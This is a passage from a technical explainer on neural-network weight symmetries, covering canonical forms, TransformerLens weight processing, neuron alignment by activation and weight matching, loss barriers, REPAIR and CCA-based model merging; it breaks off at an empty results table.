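Neither network has a redundant neuron, and ReLU has no sign flips, so the other two steps change nothing, and both networks end with the same weights.

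Tanh and sine neurons with several inputs need a sign rule that takes all the incoming weights into account. The rule could, for example, make their sum or the first nonzero weight positive.

In a deep network, each layer should go through all the steps before the next layer starts, because sorting one layer rearranges the incoming weights of the next, and flipping a neuron's sign changes the signs of weights in the next layer. *A Canonicalization Perspective on Invariant and Equivariant Learning* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of why the order matters. A rule that ignores the order of a vector's entries cannot choose a sign for (−1, 1), because swapping the entries gives the same result as flipping the sign, (1, −1). A neuron with these incoming weights therefore has no preferred sign until the neurons of the previous layer have fixed positions.

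### Choosing one factorisation for an attention head

An attention head's query and key matrices affect its output only through their product W_QW_Kᵀ, at least without rotary encoding. A canonical form can start from this product, which is the same for all equivalent heads, and split it into two matrices by a fixed rule. The singular value decomposition, which factors any matrix as USVᵀ, provides such a rule. U and V each have columns of length one that are at right angles to each other. S is diagonal, and its entries, the singular values, are never negative and run from largest to smallest.

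The documentation of TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*, part of an open-source library for examining the inner workings of language models, gives these formulas in slightly different notation:

- From W_QW_Kᵀ = USVᵀ, set W_Q = U√S and W_K = V√S.
- From W_VW_O = USVᵀ, set W_V = US and W_O = Vᵀ.

Queries and keys play similar roles, so each gets half of their shared scale. The value matrix gets all of the scale it shares with the output matrix, so the output matrix no longer changes the length of the vectors it multiplies.

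A head of size one with query weights (3, 4) and key weights (0, 2) is equivalent to one with query weights (30, 40) and key weights (0, 0.2), because both have the same product. The only nonzero singular value of that product is 10, so the rule gives both heads query weights of about (1.90, 2.53) and key weights of about (0, 3.16).

A value bias can move into the output bias. The library treats each query or key bias as an extra row of its weight matrix, as if every input had an additional entry equal to one. It decomposes the product of the enlarged matrices and then separates the biases again.

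The decomposition does not fix the signs, since flipping the signs of a column of U and the matching column of V leaves the product unchanged. A complete canonical form also needs a sign rule and an order for the heads, such as sorting them by their largest singular value. Heads that share one value matrix must keep sharing it, which can be done by placing their output matrices side by side and decomposing the product of this combined matrix with the shared one.

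In a model with rotary encoding, these formulas would change what the query and key matrices compute. The only freedom left is to rotate and scale each pair of entries. One possible rule is to scale each pair so that its query and key weights have equal length, then rotate it so that the query weights for the first coordinate of the residual stream point along the positive first axis.

Göbel, Ebelt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight-Space Physics*, use a different method to remove the freedom to multiply by an invertible matrix, in networks that generate samples for physics simulations. In effect, they multiply a weight matrix by the inverse of its own first square block, which turns that block into the identity matrix. Any further change of this kind would alter the block, so only one representative remains, with no signs left to choose. The same method could be applied to a query matrix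 without rotary encoding. It fails if the block has no inverse, and it produces very large numbers if the block is close to having none.

### Weight processing in TransformerLens

TransformerLens offers the attention formulas as one of several options that simplify a model's weights:

| Option | What it does | Why the predictions stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Fold LayerNorm | Moves the normalisation's scale and shift into the next weights and biases | Two linear steps in a row equal one |
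| Centre writing weights | Subtracts the mean from everything written to the residual stream | LayerNorm subtracts it anyway |
| Centre unembedding | Subtracts the mean from the matrix that gives each token its final score | Softmax ignores a shift common to all scores |
| Fold value biases | Moves value biases into the output bias | Each token's attention weights sum to one |
| Refactor attention matrices | Applies the singular value decomposition | The products stay the same |

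Centring the unembedding changes the raw scores but not the probabilities, so it counts as a parameter symmetry only if the output is taken to be the probabilities. Centring the writing weights is valid for LayerNorm but not for RMSNorm, which does not subtract the mean. Even its developers are unsure how useful this option is. TransformerLens' *further comments* says "I have no idea!" about why removing the mean direction should help.

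TransformerLens' older loader, *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer*, applies every option in the table by default except the attention refactoring, which the developers label experimental. Since version 3.0, the library's new loader keeps the raw weights unless the user calls enable_compatibility_mode. According to TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode*, that function overwrites the weights in place, and users should call it only once. Two people who load the same model with different versions of the library can therefore get different weights, so a report of results should state the version and the settings.

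The library makes a model easier to read but does not produce a full canonical form, because none of these options sorts neurons or heads, or fixes the rotation of the residual stream. Two scrambled copies of a model will usually still look different after processing.

### How a small change reverses the order

Suppose a layer has two neurons with incoming weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) and biases 0.500 and 0.501, and the rule sorts neurons by bias, smallest first. Lowering the larger bias by 0.002, to 0.499, reverses the order:

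| | First position | Second position |
|---|---|---|
| Before | weights (1, 0), bias 0.500 | weights (0, 1), bias 0.501 |
| After | weights (0, 1), bias 0.499 | weights (1, 0), bias 0.500 |

The original networks are 0.002 apart, but their canonical forms are about 2 apart, and farther if the neurons' outgoing weights differ. Averaging the two forms would give both neurons the incoming weights (0.5, 0.5), so the layer's output would depend only on the sum of its two inputs.

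A wide layer is likely to contain values that are very close together. If 512 biases fell at random between 0 and 1, neighbouring values would be about 0.002 apart on average, and the closest pair about 0.000004 apart. Rounding can also create exact ties. The 16-bit format bfloat16, which many language models use, stores both 0.500 and 0.501 as 0.5. If a program leaves tied neurons in their original order, scrambled copies of the same network can get different forms, so the rule needs to use other weights to break ties.

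Kutomanov finds the same weakness in other sorting rules. Sorting neurons by their first weight, then by their second and so on, fails when the first weights are close. Sorting by how often or how strongly each neuron is active depends on the choice of data, and a slight change in the weights can switch a neuron on or off for inputs near its boundary. The usual solution is to align the network with a reference network.

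### Why no rule avoids the jumps

A better sorting rule cannot solve this. Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024) prove in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* that reordering two or more vectors of dimension two or more has no continuous canonical form, meaning one whose change shrinks to zero as the change in the vectors does. They credit the observation about reordering to Zhang and colleagues (2020). Their paper is about sets of points in space, but the theorem also applies to neurons, since each neuron is a vector of weights.

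A small change barely alters a sorted list of plain numbers. Sorting 0.500 and 0.501 gives (0.500, 0.501), and after the change above it gives (0.499, 0.500). But sorting neurons produces a jump because each neuron's other weights change position along with its bias.

The simplest case to prove uses two opposite points on a circle, p and −p. A canonical form has to list one of them first, and the choice may depend only on the points' positions, not their labels. If a continuous rule lists p first, it must keep listing p first as both points rotate together around the circle, because switching to −p would mean a jump across the circle. After half a turn, p and −p have swapped places. The points occupy the same two positions as at the start, so the rule must again list the point at p's original position first. That point is now −p, but continuity requires p to be first. This is a contradiction,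 so the rule must jump somewhere during the half turn.

The argument extends to more vectors and higher dimensions, because the circle can lie in any plane of the larger space while the other vectors stay fixed away from it. Changing the sorting rule only moves the jump. Sorting by horizontal position causes a jump when one point is directly above the other, and sorting by vertical position causes one when the points are side by side.

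The theorem does not establish how often trained networks lie near a jump. If neurons are sorted by bias, each pair has a potential jump where their biases are equal, and a layer of 512 neurons has 130,816 pairs. How much this matters depends on the gaps between the sorted values and on how much the weights are likely to change, both of which can be measured for a given network.

Dym and colleagues propose sorting the vectors along several directions and giving each resulting order a weight based on the smallest gap between any two vectors in that direction. The weight falls to zero as two vectors get close to swapping places, so any quantity averaged over the orders changes smoothly. For n distinct vectors of dimension d, n(d − 1) directions are enough, but with equal weights the average would have to cover all n! orders.

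They tested this on images of handwritten digits, each converted into a set of 100 points in random order. A classifier with no treatment of order got 25.5% of the digits right. Sorting the points by horizontal position raised this to 85.6%, despite the jumps, and averaging over 25 sampled orders, which removes the instability, gave up to 88.7%. However, the data were not network weights, and the method suits models that take weights as input to make a prediction. It does not produce one set of weights to store or merge, because averaging the weights over different orders would mix unrelated neurons.

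### Signs, rotations and near-equal singular values

Sign rules also cause jumps. Suppose a tanh neuron has incoming weights (1, −0.999), and the rule chooses the sign that makes their sum positive. The sum is 0.001, so the neuron stays as it is. If the second weight changes to −1.001, the sum becomes −0.001, and the rule flips the weights to (−1, 1.001). A change of 0.002 in one weight has moved the canonical form by about 2.8. The half-turn argument applies here too, with p and −p as the two versions of one neuron, so no sign rule can be continuous for vectors with two or more entries.

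Dym and colleagues also prove that rotations have no continuous canonical form when there are at least as many vectors as dimensions. If reflections are also allowed, the result requires more vectors than dimensions. The residual stream meets this condition in ordinary language models, because the vocabulary alone usually supplies more vectors than the stream has dimensions. The pairs of entries in rotary encoding meet it too. The rule suggested above for those pairs lines up query weights with the axis, and its output jumps when those weights are close to zero.

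Ma and colleagues describe a related ambiguity for eigenvectors, the directions that a matrix only stretches. If two eigenvalues are equal, any two perpendicular directions in the plane of their eigenvectors are equally valid. Equal singular values cause the same problem for attention heads, and nearly equal ones make the singular directions unstable. For example, the matrix with rows (1.001, 0) and (0, 0.999) has its singular directions along the axes, while the matrix with rows (1, 0.001) and (0.001, 1) has them along the diagonals. Each entry differs by only 0.001, but the directions differ by 45 degrees. If the other singular values are well separated from these two, the plane that the two directions span is stable, so a comparison can treat close singular values as a group.

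Rescaling a neuron's incoming weights to length one causes trouble when those weights are tiny. The weight vectors (0.001, 0) and (0, 0.001) are almost equal, but after rescaling they become (1, 0) and (0, 1). The outgoing weights shrink by a factor of 1,000 to compensate, so the neuron may hardly affect the output but still add a lot to the distance between two canonical forms.

Göbel and colleagues report a practical cost of canonical forms. Each of their physics networks belongs to one setting of two physical constants. They trained several models to generate a network's weights for new settings, using example networks that came from two seeds. Their score measures how well the generated network samples the physical system, with 1 as the best possible value:

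| Model that generates the weights | Trained on raw weights | Trained on canonical weights |
|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| Autoencoder | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Göbel and colleagues' own model | 0.78 | 0.88 |

They explain the losses by saying that canonical weights vary less smoothly with the physical constants. Their own model learns its internal summary by predicting it from the constants, not by reconstructing the weights, which may be why it improved. The scores measure the generated networks, not the jumps, so they support this explanation only indirectly. But the scores do show that putting weights into canonical form can make a later task harder.

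### Learning a canonical form

*Symmetry-Aware Graph Metanetwork Autoencoders* (Boufalis, Carrasco-Pollo and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed rule with a trained network. Its encoder takes another network as a graph, with neurons as nodes and weights as connections, and compresses it into a single vector. By design, reordering or rescaling the neurons does not change this vector. A decoder then turns the vector into a full set of weights, so equivalent networks get the same decoded weights.

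The encoder and decoder are trained so that the decoded network matches the original's outputs, not its weights. The researchers tried the method on two kinds of small network. One kind uses sine neurons and stores a single image of a handwritten digit by outputting the brightness at each position. The other classifies small photographs with three convolutional layers of 16 channels each. The training sets contained 55,000 image-storing networks and about 6,000 classifiers for each of two activation functions. The encoder had four layers, and the decoder had two hidden layers. For comparison, the researchers trained a version whose encoder ignores order but not scale or sign.

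The decoded networks only approximate the originals:

| Measure on test networks | Order and scale or sign | Order only |
|---|---|---|
| Image storage: mean squared error per pixel | 0.0106 | 0.0135 |
| ReLU classifiers: average change in accuracy | 1.11 points | 1.42 points |
| Tanh classifiers: average change in accuracy | 0.90 points | 1.13 points |

Two classifiers with the same accuracy can still compute different functions, since they can make the same number of mistakes on different photographs. Better training might reduce the errors a method makes when it puts networks into standard form, but Dym and colleagues' theorem implies that it cannot remove them for every network. If a continuous method gives equivalent networks the same result, then for some networks that result will not be exactly equivalent to the original.

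Boufalis and colleagues then tested straight lines between pairs of decoded networks. For image storage, they scrambled a network by its symmetries and added a little noise. Before decoding, the line between the two networks' weights had a large loss barrier. Decoding almost removed it, and so did an extended version of Ainsworth and colleagues' alignment method. The result for classifiers is more informative because the networks in each pair computed different functions. Across 20 pairs, accuracy fell sharply halfway along the line even after alignment. Between decoded networks, it changed almost steadily from the weaker network's accuracy to the stronger one's.

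This path is smoother than the one alignment gave, but its ends are only approximate copies of the original networks. Because the change along the path was steady, the average was no better than the stronger network, so the experiment does not show a gain from merging. The order-only version did about as well on classifiers, which suggests that scale mattered little for this purpose. Using the method on another architecture requires a large collection of trained networks and an encoder that handles that architecture's symmetries. The main encoder did not yet support transformers.

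### Checks before relying on a canonical form

The original and canonical networks should give equal outputs. The comparison should use both real and random inputs and measure the largest difference as well as the average. After centring the unembedding, it should use probabilities, because centring changes the raw scores. Small discrepancies can come from rounding. According to TransformerLens' *Special Cases*, a test of the mixture-of-experts model Mixtral in 16-bit precision found errors in the scores with a standard deviation of about 0.002. In mixture-of-experts models, a small error can send a token to a different expert. Repeating the comparison in 32-bit or 64-bit precision helps to distinguish rounding from a mistake in the procedure, since rounding errors should shrink.

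To test a procedure, the user applies random reorderings, rescalings and other symmetries from the list to a network, then puts every copy into canonical form. The results should agree up to rounding, and running the procedure on its own output should change nothing. This catches missing tie-breaks and steps in the wrong order. For example, Göbel and colleagues' written procedure turns a block of columns into the identity matrix and then sorts the columns. Sorting can move columns out of that block, so two scrambled copies may end up with different forms. Sorting first avoids this, because the values that determine the order do not depend on creating the identity block. The test cannot reveal a symmetry that is missing from the list.

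The form should also be stable under small noise. The noise should match the intended use, such as rounding error for comparing copies of a file, or the typical change over a few training steps for comparing successive versions of one model. To test stability, the user makes many noisy copies of the network. For each copy, the user counts how many neurons change position and divides the distance between the two networks' canonical forms by the distance between their weights before conversion. In the two-neuron sorting example, this ratio is about 1,000. If many neurons move, or if the ratio is often that large, position-by-position comparisons of canonical weights will mostly reflect the sorting rule, and aligning the networks is safer.

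## Matching the neurons of two networks

Most practical work keeps one network fixed and reorders the neurons of the other to match it, instead of putting each into canonical form. Canonical forms that sort the neurons are often too unstable for comparing separate training runs. This alignment compares whole neurons and chooses the order that gives the best overall match. A slight change in the weights can still change the best order abruptly, but only when two orders fit almost equally well, so choosing the worse one barely worsens the match.

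### Loss barriers and the single-basin conjecture

The usual test of an alignment is whether the loss stays low on the straight line between the two networks' weights. If θ_A and θ_B are the two complete lists of weights and L is the loss, the loss barrier is

B = max L((1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B) − ½(L(θ_A) + L(θ_B)),

where the maximum is over all λ from 0 to 1. At λ = 0 the network is A, at λ = 1 it is B, and at λ = ½ it is their average. If both ends have a loss of 0.1 and the loss peaks at 0.9 in between, the barrier is 0.8. Two networks with a barrier close to zero are linearly mode connected.

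Some papers, including *REPAIR* (Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues, 2022), subtract (1 − λ)L(θ_A) + λL(θ_B) instead of the plain average of the two losses. The results differ when one network has a lower loss than the other. If the loss rises steadily from 0.2 at one end of the line to 0.4 at the other, subtracting the plain average gives a barrier of 0.1, while subtracting the weighted average gives zero. Neither formula can give a negative number, because both include the ends of the line. To tell whether the averaged network is better than both originals, readers therefore need the loss at the midpoint, because a barrier of zero doesn't show this.

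In 2021 Entezari and colleagues conjectured that, for wide enough networks, nearly all the solutions that stochastic gradient descent (the standard training method) finds become linearly mode connected once their neurons are suitably reordered. This is known as the single-basin conjecture, a basin being a region of low loss without barriers. Ainsworth and colleagues point out that experiments can hardly refute it for a realistically wide network. There are too many orders to try, and a failed search does not prove that no good order exists.

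### Matching by activations

Ainsworth and colleagues proposed three ways to find the order. The first runs both networks on the same inputs and pairs neurons that respond alike. For each layer, it chooses the order that minimises the total squared difference between the paired neurons' activations. Using correlations instead worked equally well in their tests.

Suppose a layer has three neurons, with these correlations between the two networks:

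| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| A3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

A matching picks one entry from each row and each column, and the aim is to make their sum as large as possible. There are six possibilities:

| A1, A2 and A3 paired with | Sum |
|---|---|
| B1, B2, B3 | 0.9 + 0.2 + 0.6 = 1.7 |
| B1, B3, B2 | 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.5 |
| B2, B1, B3 | 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 2.2 |
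| B2, B3, B1 | 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.2 |
| B3, B1, B2 | 0.1 + 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.2 |
| B3, B2, B1 | 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.4 |

The best matching assigns A1 to B2, even though A1 is more similar to B1. Taking the highest correlation first would pair A1 with B1 and leave A2 with a poor match, for a total correlation of only 1.7.

Matching the neurons in a layer by correlation is a linear assignment problem. Standard methods such as the Hungarian algorithm solve it exactly without trying every order, so it remains practical for wide layers. Each layer can be matched separately, because reordering one layer does not change how strongly the neurons in another layer correlate. The method needs data, and the result can depend on which inputs the user chooses.

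### Matching by weights

The second method needs no data. It searches for the order of B's neurons that brings B's weights as close as possible to A's in straight-line distance. Reordering does not change the length of B's weight vector, so minimising the distance is the same as maximising the dot product of the two weight vectors.

Here the layers depend on each other. Reordering one layer also rearranges the incoming weights of the next, so the best order for a layer depends on the orders of its neighbours. Ainsworth and colleagues handle this by coordinate descent, which improves one layer at a time while holding the others fixed. Let W_ℓ be the weight matrix into layer ℓ, and let P_ℓ be the permutation matrix (all zeros except for a single 1 in each row and column) that reorders layer ℓ of network B. The algorithm has four steps:

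1. Leave every layer of B in its original order.
2. Go through the hidden layers in random order. For each one, compute the table of similarities M_ℓ = W_ℓᴬP_{ℓ−1}(W_ℓᴮ)ᵀ + (W_{ℓ+1}ᴬ)ᵀP_{ℓ+1}W_{ℓ+1}ᴮ.
3. Solve the linear assignment problem for M_ℓ, and use the solution as the new P_ℓ.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no order changes.

The first term of M_ℓ compares the neurons' incoming weights, and the second compares their outgoing weights. The input and output keep their order throughout.

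An example from Ainsworth and colleagues, with a small constant set to 0.1, shows why both terms matter. Two networks each have one input, two hidden layers with two neurons per layer, one output and no activation function. In both networks, the first layer's incoming weights are 1 and 1.1, and each second-layer neuron receives input only from the first-layer neuron in the same position.

| | Second-layer weights | Output weights | Function |
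|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1 and 0.1 | 1 and 0 | x |
| Network B | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 1.1x |

Network A sends its signal through the first position and B through the second. A method that goes through the layers once and compares only incoming weights finds the first layers identical, so it swaps nothing there, and it then sees no reason to swap the second layer either. The average of the two networks computes about 0.55x. Coordinate descent reaches a better answer:

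| Update | Score for keeping the order | Score for swapping | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 2.31 | 2.20 | Keep |
| Second layer | 0.10 | 1.00 | Swap |
| First layer again | 2.21 | 3.20 | Swap |

A further pass changes nothing. The averaged network now computes 1.05x, halfway between the two originals. The algorithm needs repeated passes because it could find the first layer's correct order only after the second layer had changed.

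The effect is large in real networks. Ainsworth and colleagues matched and averaged two ResNet50 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The averaged network had an accuracy of 51% when they ran the algorithm until the matching stopped changing, but only about 7% after a single pass. The canonical forms described earlier also go through the layers once, from first to last, so they have the same weakness.

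### Learning the order, and why a hard problem is manageable

The third method trains the order of B's neurons directly to reduce the loss of the averaged network. It keeps an adjustable set of weights, which starts as a copy of A's. At each step, it finds the reordering of B closest to those weights, averages the reordered B with A, and measures the loss. The reordering step has no useful gradient because orders cannot change gradually. The method therefore computes the gradient as if that step were absent and uses it to update the adjustable weights, a technique called a straight-through estimator. This method gave the best results of the three, but the improvement was fairly small and it took by far the most computation.

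Weight matching is NP-hard for networks with two or more hidden layers, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a result arbitrarily close to the best. They also state that no such method can guarantee a result within a constant factor of the best, but their proof does not establish this stronger claim. With a single hidden layer, weight matching is an ordinary assignment problem and can be solved exactly.

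The hardness result concerns the worst case, so trained networks may still be easy to match. Each update of coordinate descent finds the best order for one layer while the others stay fixed, so it never lowers the total score. Because there are finitely many orders, the algorithm must stop, but it may stop where only changing several layers at once would raise the score. In a handful of tests on a network with randomly shuffled neurons, it recovered the exact shuffle within three or four passes. It took 3 seconds for a network with three layers of 512 neurons and 33 seconds for ResNet50. Matching can also produce a low barrier without reaching the highest possible score.

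Matching is less reliable for independently trained networks than for shuffled copies. *$C^2M^3$* (Crisostomi, Fumero and colleagues, 2024) reports that the accuracy of the averaged network varied by up to 10% depending only on the random order in which coordinate descent visited the layers. Anyone using coordinate descent should therefore run it several times and report the spread. The paper's own method removes this source of variation by updating all the layers at once, and it reached about the same accuracy on pairs of networks.

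### What the 2022 experiments found

All three methods gave a barrier of zero between fully connected networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, weight matching produced the first zero barrier between independently trained ResNets, a family of image classifiers whose layers add to a running signal. The barrier was substantial between ResNet20s of standard width, shrank as the networks got wider, and disappeared at 32 times the standard width. On ImageNet, matching lowered the barrier between standard-width ResNet50s by 67%.

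Ainsworth and colleagues could not connect networks in the early stages of training. That may have been a failure of the search. They cite work from the same year by Benzing and colleagues, who found that the order obtained at the end of training also connects the two networks' random starting weights. Other known failures included:

- VGG networks (a family of image classifiers without the running signal) trained on MNIST
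- fully connected MNIST networks trained with an unsuitable learning rate (the size of the training steps), which was too low with plain gradient descent or too high with the Adam optimiser
- ConvNeXt, an image classifier whose design leaves few neurons free to change places

They also constructed two networks that no reordering of neurons can connect. Each takes two numbers between −1 and 1 and detects when x₁ is negative and x₂ is positive. Both compute the same function on this range, −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₂), but network A tests x₂ in its first layer and x₁ in its second, while network B does the reverse. With two neurons in each of two hidden layers, there are four possible reorderings, and all of them leave a barrier. Without reordering, the first-layer weights of A and B cancel exactly when averaged, so the averaged network ignores its input.

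The example shows that two networks can agree on all their data and still have no neurons that correspond layer by layer. It does not refute the conjecture, which covers only solutions that training finds. Ainsworth and colleagues conclude that connectivity comes from the training method and not from the architecture alone.

### Why averaged networks lose their signal

Even well-matched neurons are rarely identical. According to Jordan and colleagues, the activations of paired neurons typically have a correlation of only about 0.4. If two neurons have equal variance (a measure of how much their activations vary across inputs) and correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

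Var((X₁ + X₂)/2) = ½(1 + ρ)·Var(X₁).

With ρ = 0.4, the average keeps 70% of the original variance because the parts that differ between the neurons tend to cancel out. The calculation is exact only for the first layer, before the activation function, but the loss appears to compound with depth. In an average of two 35-layer networks, the variance fell almost to zero by the last layer, so the averaged network responded nearly the same way to every input. Jordan and colleagues call this variance collapse.

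Their correction, REPAIR, rescales and shifts each neuron of the averaged network so that its mean and standard deviation (the square root of the variance) each equal the average of the two original networks' values. In the example above, the scaling factor is 1/√0.7, or about 1.2. For deeper layers, the method measures the averaged network's activations on about 5,000 training examples. It can then absorb the corrections into the weights, so the network keeps its original architecture.

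| Networks | Accuracy of the average before REPAIR | After REPAIR | Points below the originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 66.0% | 94.1% | 1.4 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | Below 1% | 56.5% | 20.1 |
| ResNet50 at double width, ImageNet | Below 1% | 64.2% | 12.9 |

The neurons were already aligned in every case, so poor results after alignment do not necessarily mean that the matching is wrong. REPAIR also explains a disagreement between earlier papers. In 2020 Singh and Jaggi found a 16-point drop in accuracy between carefully aligned ResNets, whereas Ainsworth and colleagues found none. Standard ResNets use BatchNorm, which normalises each neuron with averages stored during training, so it cannot correct for a loss of variance in a merged network. Ainsworth and colleagues had replaced it in their CIFAR-10 experiments with LayerNorm, which recalculates the normalisation for each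 input. At eight times the standard width, Jordan and colleagues measured 90.3% accuracy for averaged LayerNorm networks and 32.3% for averaged BatchNorm networks. After REPAIR the figures were 93.2% and 94.4%.

Combining weight matching with REPAIR requires data, which weight matching alone does not. REPAIR also moves the averaged network off the straight line between the originals, so, as Jordan and colleagues acknowledge, their results support the conjecture only in a modified form.

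### What later work adds on width and training

Wide networks seemed easier to connect because they offer more orders to choose from. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, found that very wide networks can be averaged without any alignment. They trained networks at 16 or 32 times the standard width and measured how far the average fell below the originals:

| Networks | Width | Drop without alignment | Drop after weight matching |
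|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 16× | 0.5 points | None |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 16× | 2.5 points | 4.9 points |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 16× | 1.3 points | 7.0 points |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 32× | 2.7 points | 5.1 points |

The table shows that matching was not necessary, because accuracy also stayed high when the neurons were shuffled at random before averaging. It does not establish that matching does harm, because each figure is the mean of three merges, which in some cases differ by several points.

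The explanation is that these networks use only a small share of their neurons. Suppose network A used only the first half of each layer and network B only the second half. Their average would contain both networks without interference, each with its weights halved. Ito and colleagues found that trained networks come closer to this separation as they get wider. The few neurons with large signals overlap less, and each network's weights barely respond to the other's activations. The average then acts like an ensemble, which runs both networks and averages their outputs.

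Halving the weights in every layer makes the output much smaller. Without normalisation or biases, the output after ten layers would be 1/1,024 of the sum of the two networks' outputs. This does not change which category scores highest, but it makes the predicted probabilities too even, which raises the loss. Ito and colleagues corrected this by multiplying all the scores by one number, which they fitted on a fifth of the test images. Their near-zero loss barriers depend on that correction.

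The effect also depends on weight decay, a penalty during training that pulls weights towards zero. Most of the experiments used strong weight decay (0.003), and large barriers returned for VGG-11 and ResNet-20 when it was reduced to 0.0001. At moderate widths, alignment still makes a great difference, as the comparison of methods below shows. Ito and colleagues tested only small image datasets, so their results may not hold for large language models.

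Given these results, a low barrier in a very wide network may only mean that the two networks interfere little with each other when their weights are interpolated. Researchers who claim that an alignment has found corresponding neurons should also report the barrier without alignment and after a random reordering of the neurons.

Theory so far supports weaker claims than the single-basin conjecture. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) studies networks that have invertible weight matrices and no activation functions. The weight settings that give these networks zero loss can form disconnected pieces, and the paper proves that reordering neurons can bring any two settings into the same piece. The path between them may be curved, so this does not guarantee that the average of the two settings has low loss.

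The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, can also affect whether solutions are connected. In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared AdamW, the standard choice for language models, with Muon, a newer alternative. Each tends towards solutions that satisfy a different limit on the size of the weights. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, the zero-loss solutions within either limit form a single connected set if the network is wide enough. But for a network with only two hidden neurons, the researchers constructed a task on which every path between the two optimisers' solutions, straight or curved, passes through a squared-error loss of at least ½.

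They also trained small GPT-2 language models on five text collections and aligned them by a method suited to transformers, whose attention layers have continuous symmetries as well. The barriers for pairs trained with the same optimiser were:

| Optimiser | Straight line | Path with one bend |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0.26 to 0.45 | 0.04 to 0.06 |
| Muon | 0.18 to 0.43 | 0.01 to 0.06 |

The bend is a third set of weights, which the researchers trained to keep the loss low along the path. The second column therefore shows that low-loss paths exist, but not that averaging the two models works. A bent path also connected an AdamW model to a Muon model, and the loss stayed between 3.48 and 3.55 at the points the researchers reported. The separation in the two-neuron example did not appear at this scale.

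### When one neuron corresponds to several

Reordering assumes that each neuron in one network has a single counterpart in the other. *Harmony in Diversity* (Horoi, Orozco Camacho and colleagues, 2024) found that activation matching failed to pair 25% to 50% of neurons with their most correlated partner, as happened to A1 in the three-neuron example. Many neurons also had several fairly strong correlations but no near-perfect one, which suggests that the other network spreads the same information over several neurons.

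Suppose A has two uncorrelated neurons with equal variance, u and v, while B has (u + v)/√2 and (u − v)/√2. The two layers contain the same information, but no neuron in A has a correlation above 0.71 with any neuron in B. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sum of A's neurons and the weighted sum of B's that correlate most strongly, then the next such pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on. In this example, both pairs would have a correlation of 1.

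The resulting matrices P_A and P_B translate each network's activations into shared coordinates. Horoi and colleagues combine them into T = (P_B P_A⁻¹)ᵀ, which translates from B into the shared coordinates and from there into A's. They multiply B's incoming weights and biases by T and the next layer's weights by T⁻¹, then average the result with A. The test accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Networks | Originals | No alignment | Activation matching | Weight matching | CCA |
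|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 87.3 | 10.5 | 54.4 | 55.4 | 82.7 |
| VGG11 at 8× width, CIFAR-10 | 88.2 | 10.5 | 62.6 | 73.7 | 84.4 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-100 | 69.2 | 1.6 | 28.8 | 21.4 | 31.8 |
| ResNet20 at 8× width, CIFAR-100 | 78.8 | 14.0 | 72.9 | 74.3 | 75.1 |
| ResNet18 at 4× width, ImageNet | 75.4 | 0.1 | 51.5 | 45.4 | 63.6 |

CCA gave the best averaged network in every row, with its largest lead on VGG11 and a lead of less than a point on the wide ResNet20. The researchers recomputed the BatchNorm statistics only for the ResNets, so some of the VGG11 lead might disappear if every method used REPAIR. No averaged network matched the two originals, and an ensemble of the originals did better than either one alone, with 77.6% on ImageNet.

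The extra flexibility changes what network B computes, because ReLU commutes only with reorderings and positive rescalings, not with an arbitrary matrix T. Horoi and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the better match outweighs it. For merging, the accuracy of the merged network can show whether it does. But when researchers compare networks or trace a finding from one to another, the transformed B is no longer the network under study, so it is safer to use CCA to measure correspondence than to rewrite weights.

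### More than two networks

Matches between pairs of networks can contradict one another. Suppose each of three networks has a layer of two neurons whose incoming weights point in opposite directions:

| Network | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | 180° |
| B | 60° | 240° |
| C | 120° | 300° |

The best matches pair A's neuron at 0° with B's at 60°, B's at 60° with C's at 120°, and C's at 120° with A's at 180°. Following these matches from A's first neuron therefore leads to A's second neuron instead of back to the first. The half-turn that rules out a continuous canonical form also causes this inconsistency.

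Crisostomi and colleagues measured this with three trained networks. They aligned A to B, B to C and C back to A by weight matching, and the result was about 41 away from the original A in weight space. If the three alignments were consistent, the distance would be zero. The returned network computes the same function as A but has its neurons in a different order, and a barrier separates the two.

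One remedy is to align every network to a single member of the group, which makes the matches consistent but dependent on the choice of member. When Crisostomi and colleagues merged five ResNet20s at four times the standard width in this way, one choice of reference gave an accuracy of only 65%, far below the best choice. They instead give each network one permutation relative to a shared order that belongs to none of them, which they call the universe. If Pᴬ takes the shared order to A's order, the match from B to A is Pᴬ(Pᴮ)ᵀ. Going from A to B to C and back to A gives

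Pᴬ(Pᶜ)ᵀ · Pᶜ(Pᴮ)ᵀ · Pᴮ(Pᴬ)ᵀ = I,

because each permutation cancels its own transpose. No choice of permutations can produce a contradiction. The algorithm searches for those that give the highest total similarity over all pairs. At each step it solves an assignment problem for every layer of every network and moves part of the way towards the solutions, passing through blends of several orders before it settles on one.

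In merges of five networks, the shared order did at least as well as an earlier procedure by Ainsworth and colleagues, which repeatedly aligns each network to the average of the others. With REPAIR applied to both, the test accuracies were:

| Five networks | Repeated alignment to the average | Shared order |
|---|---|---|
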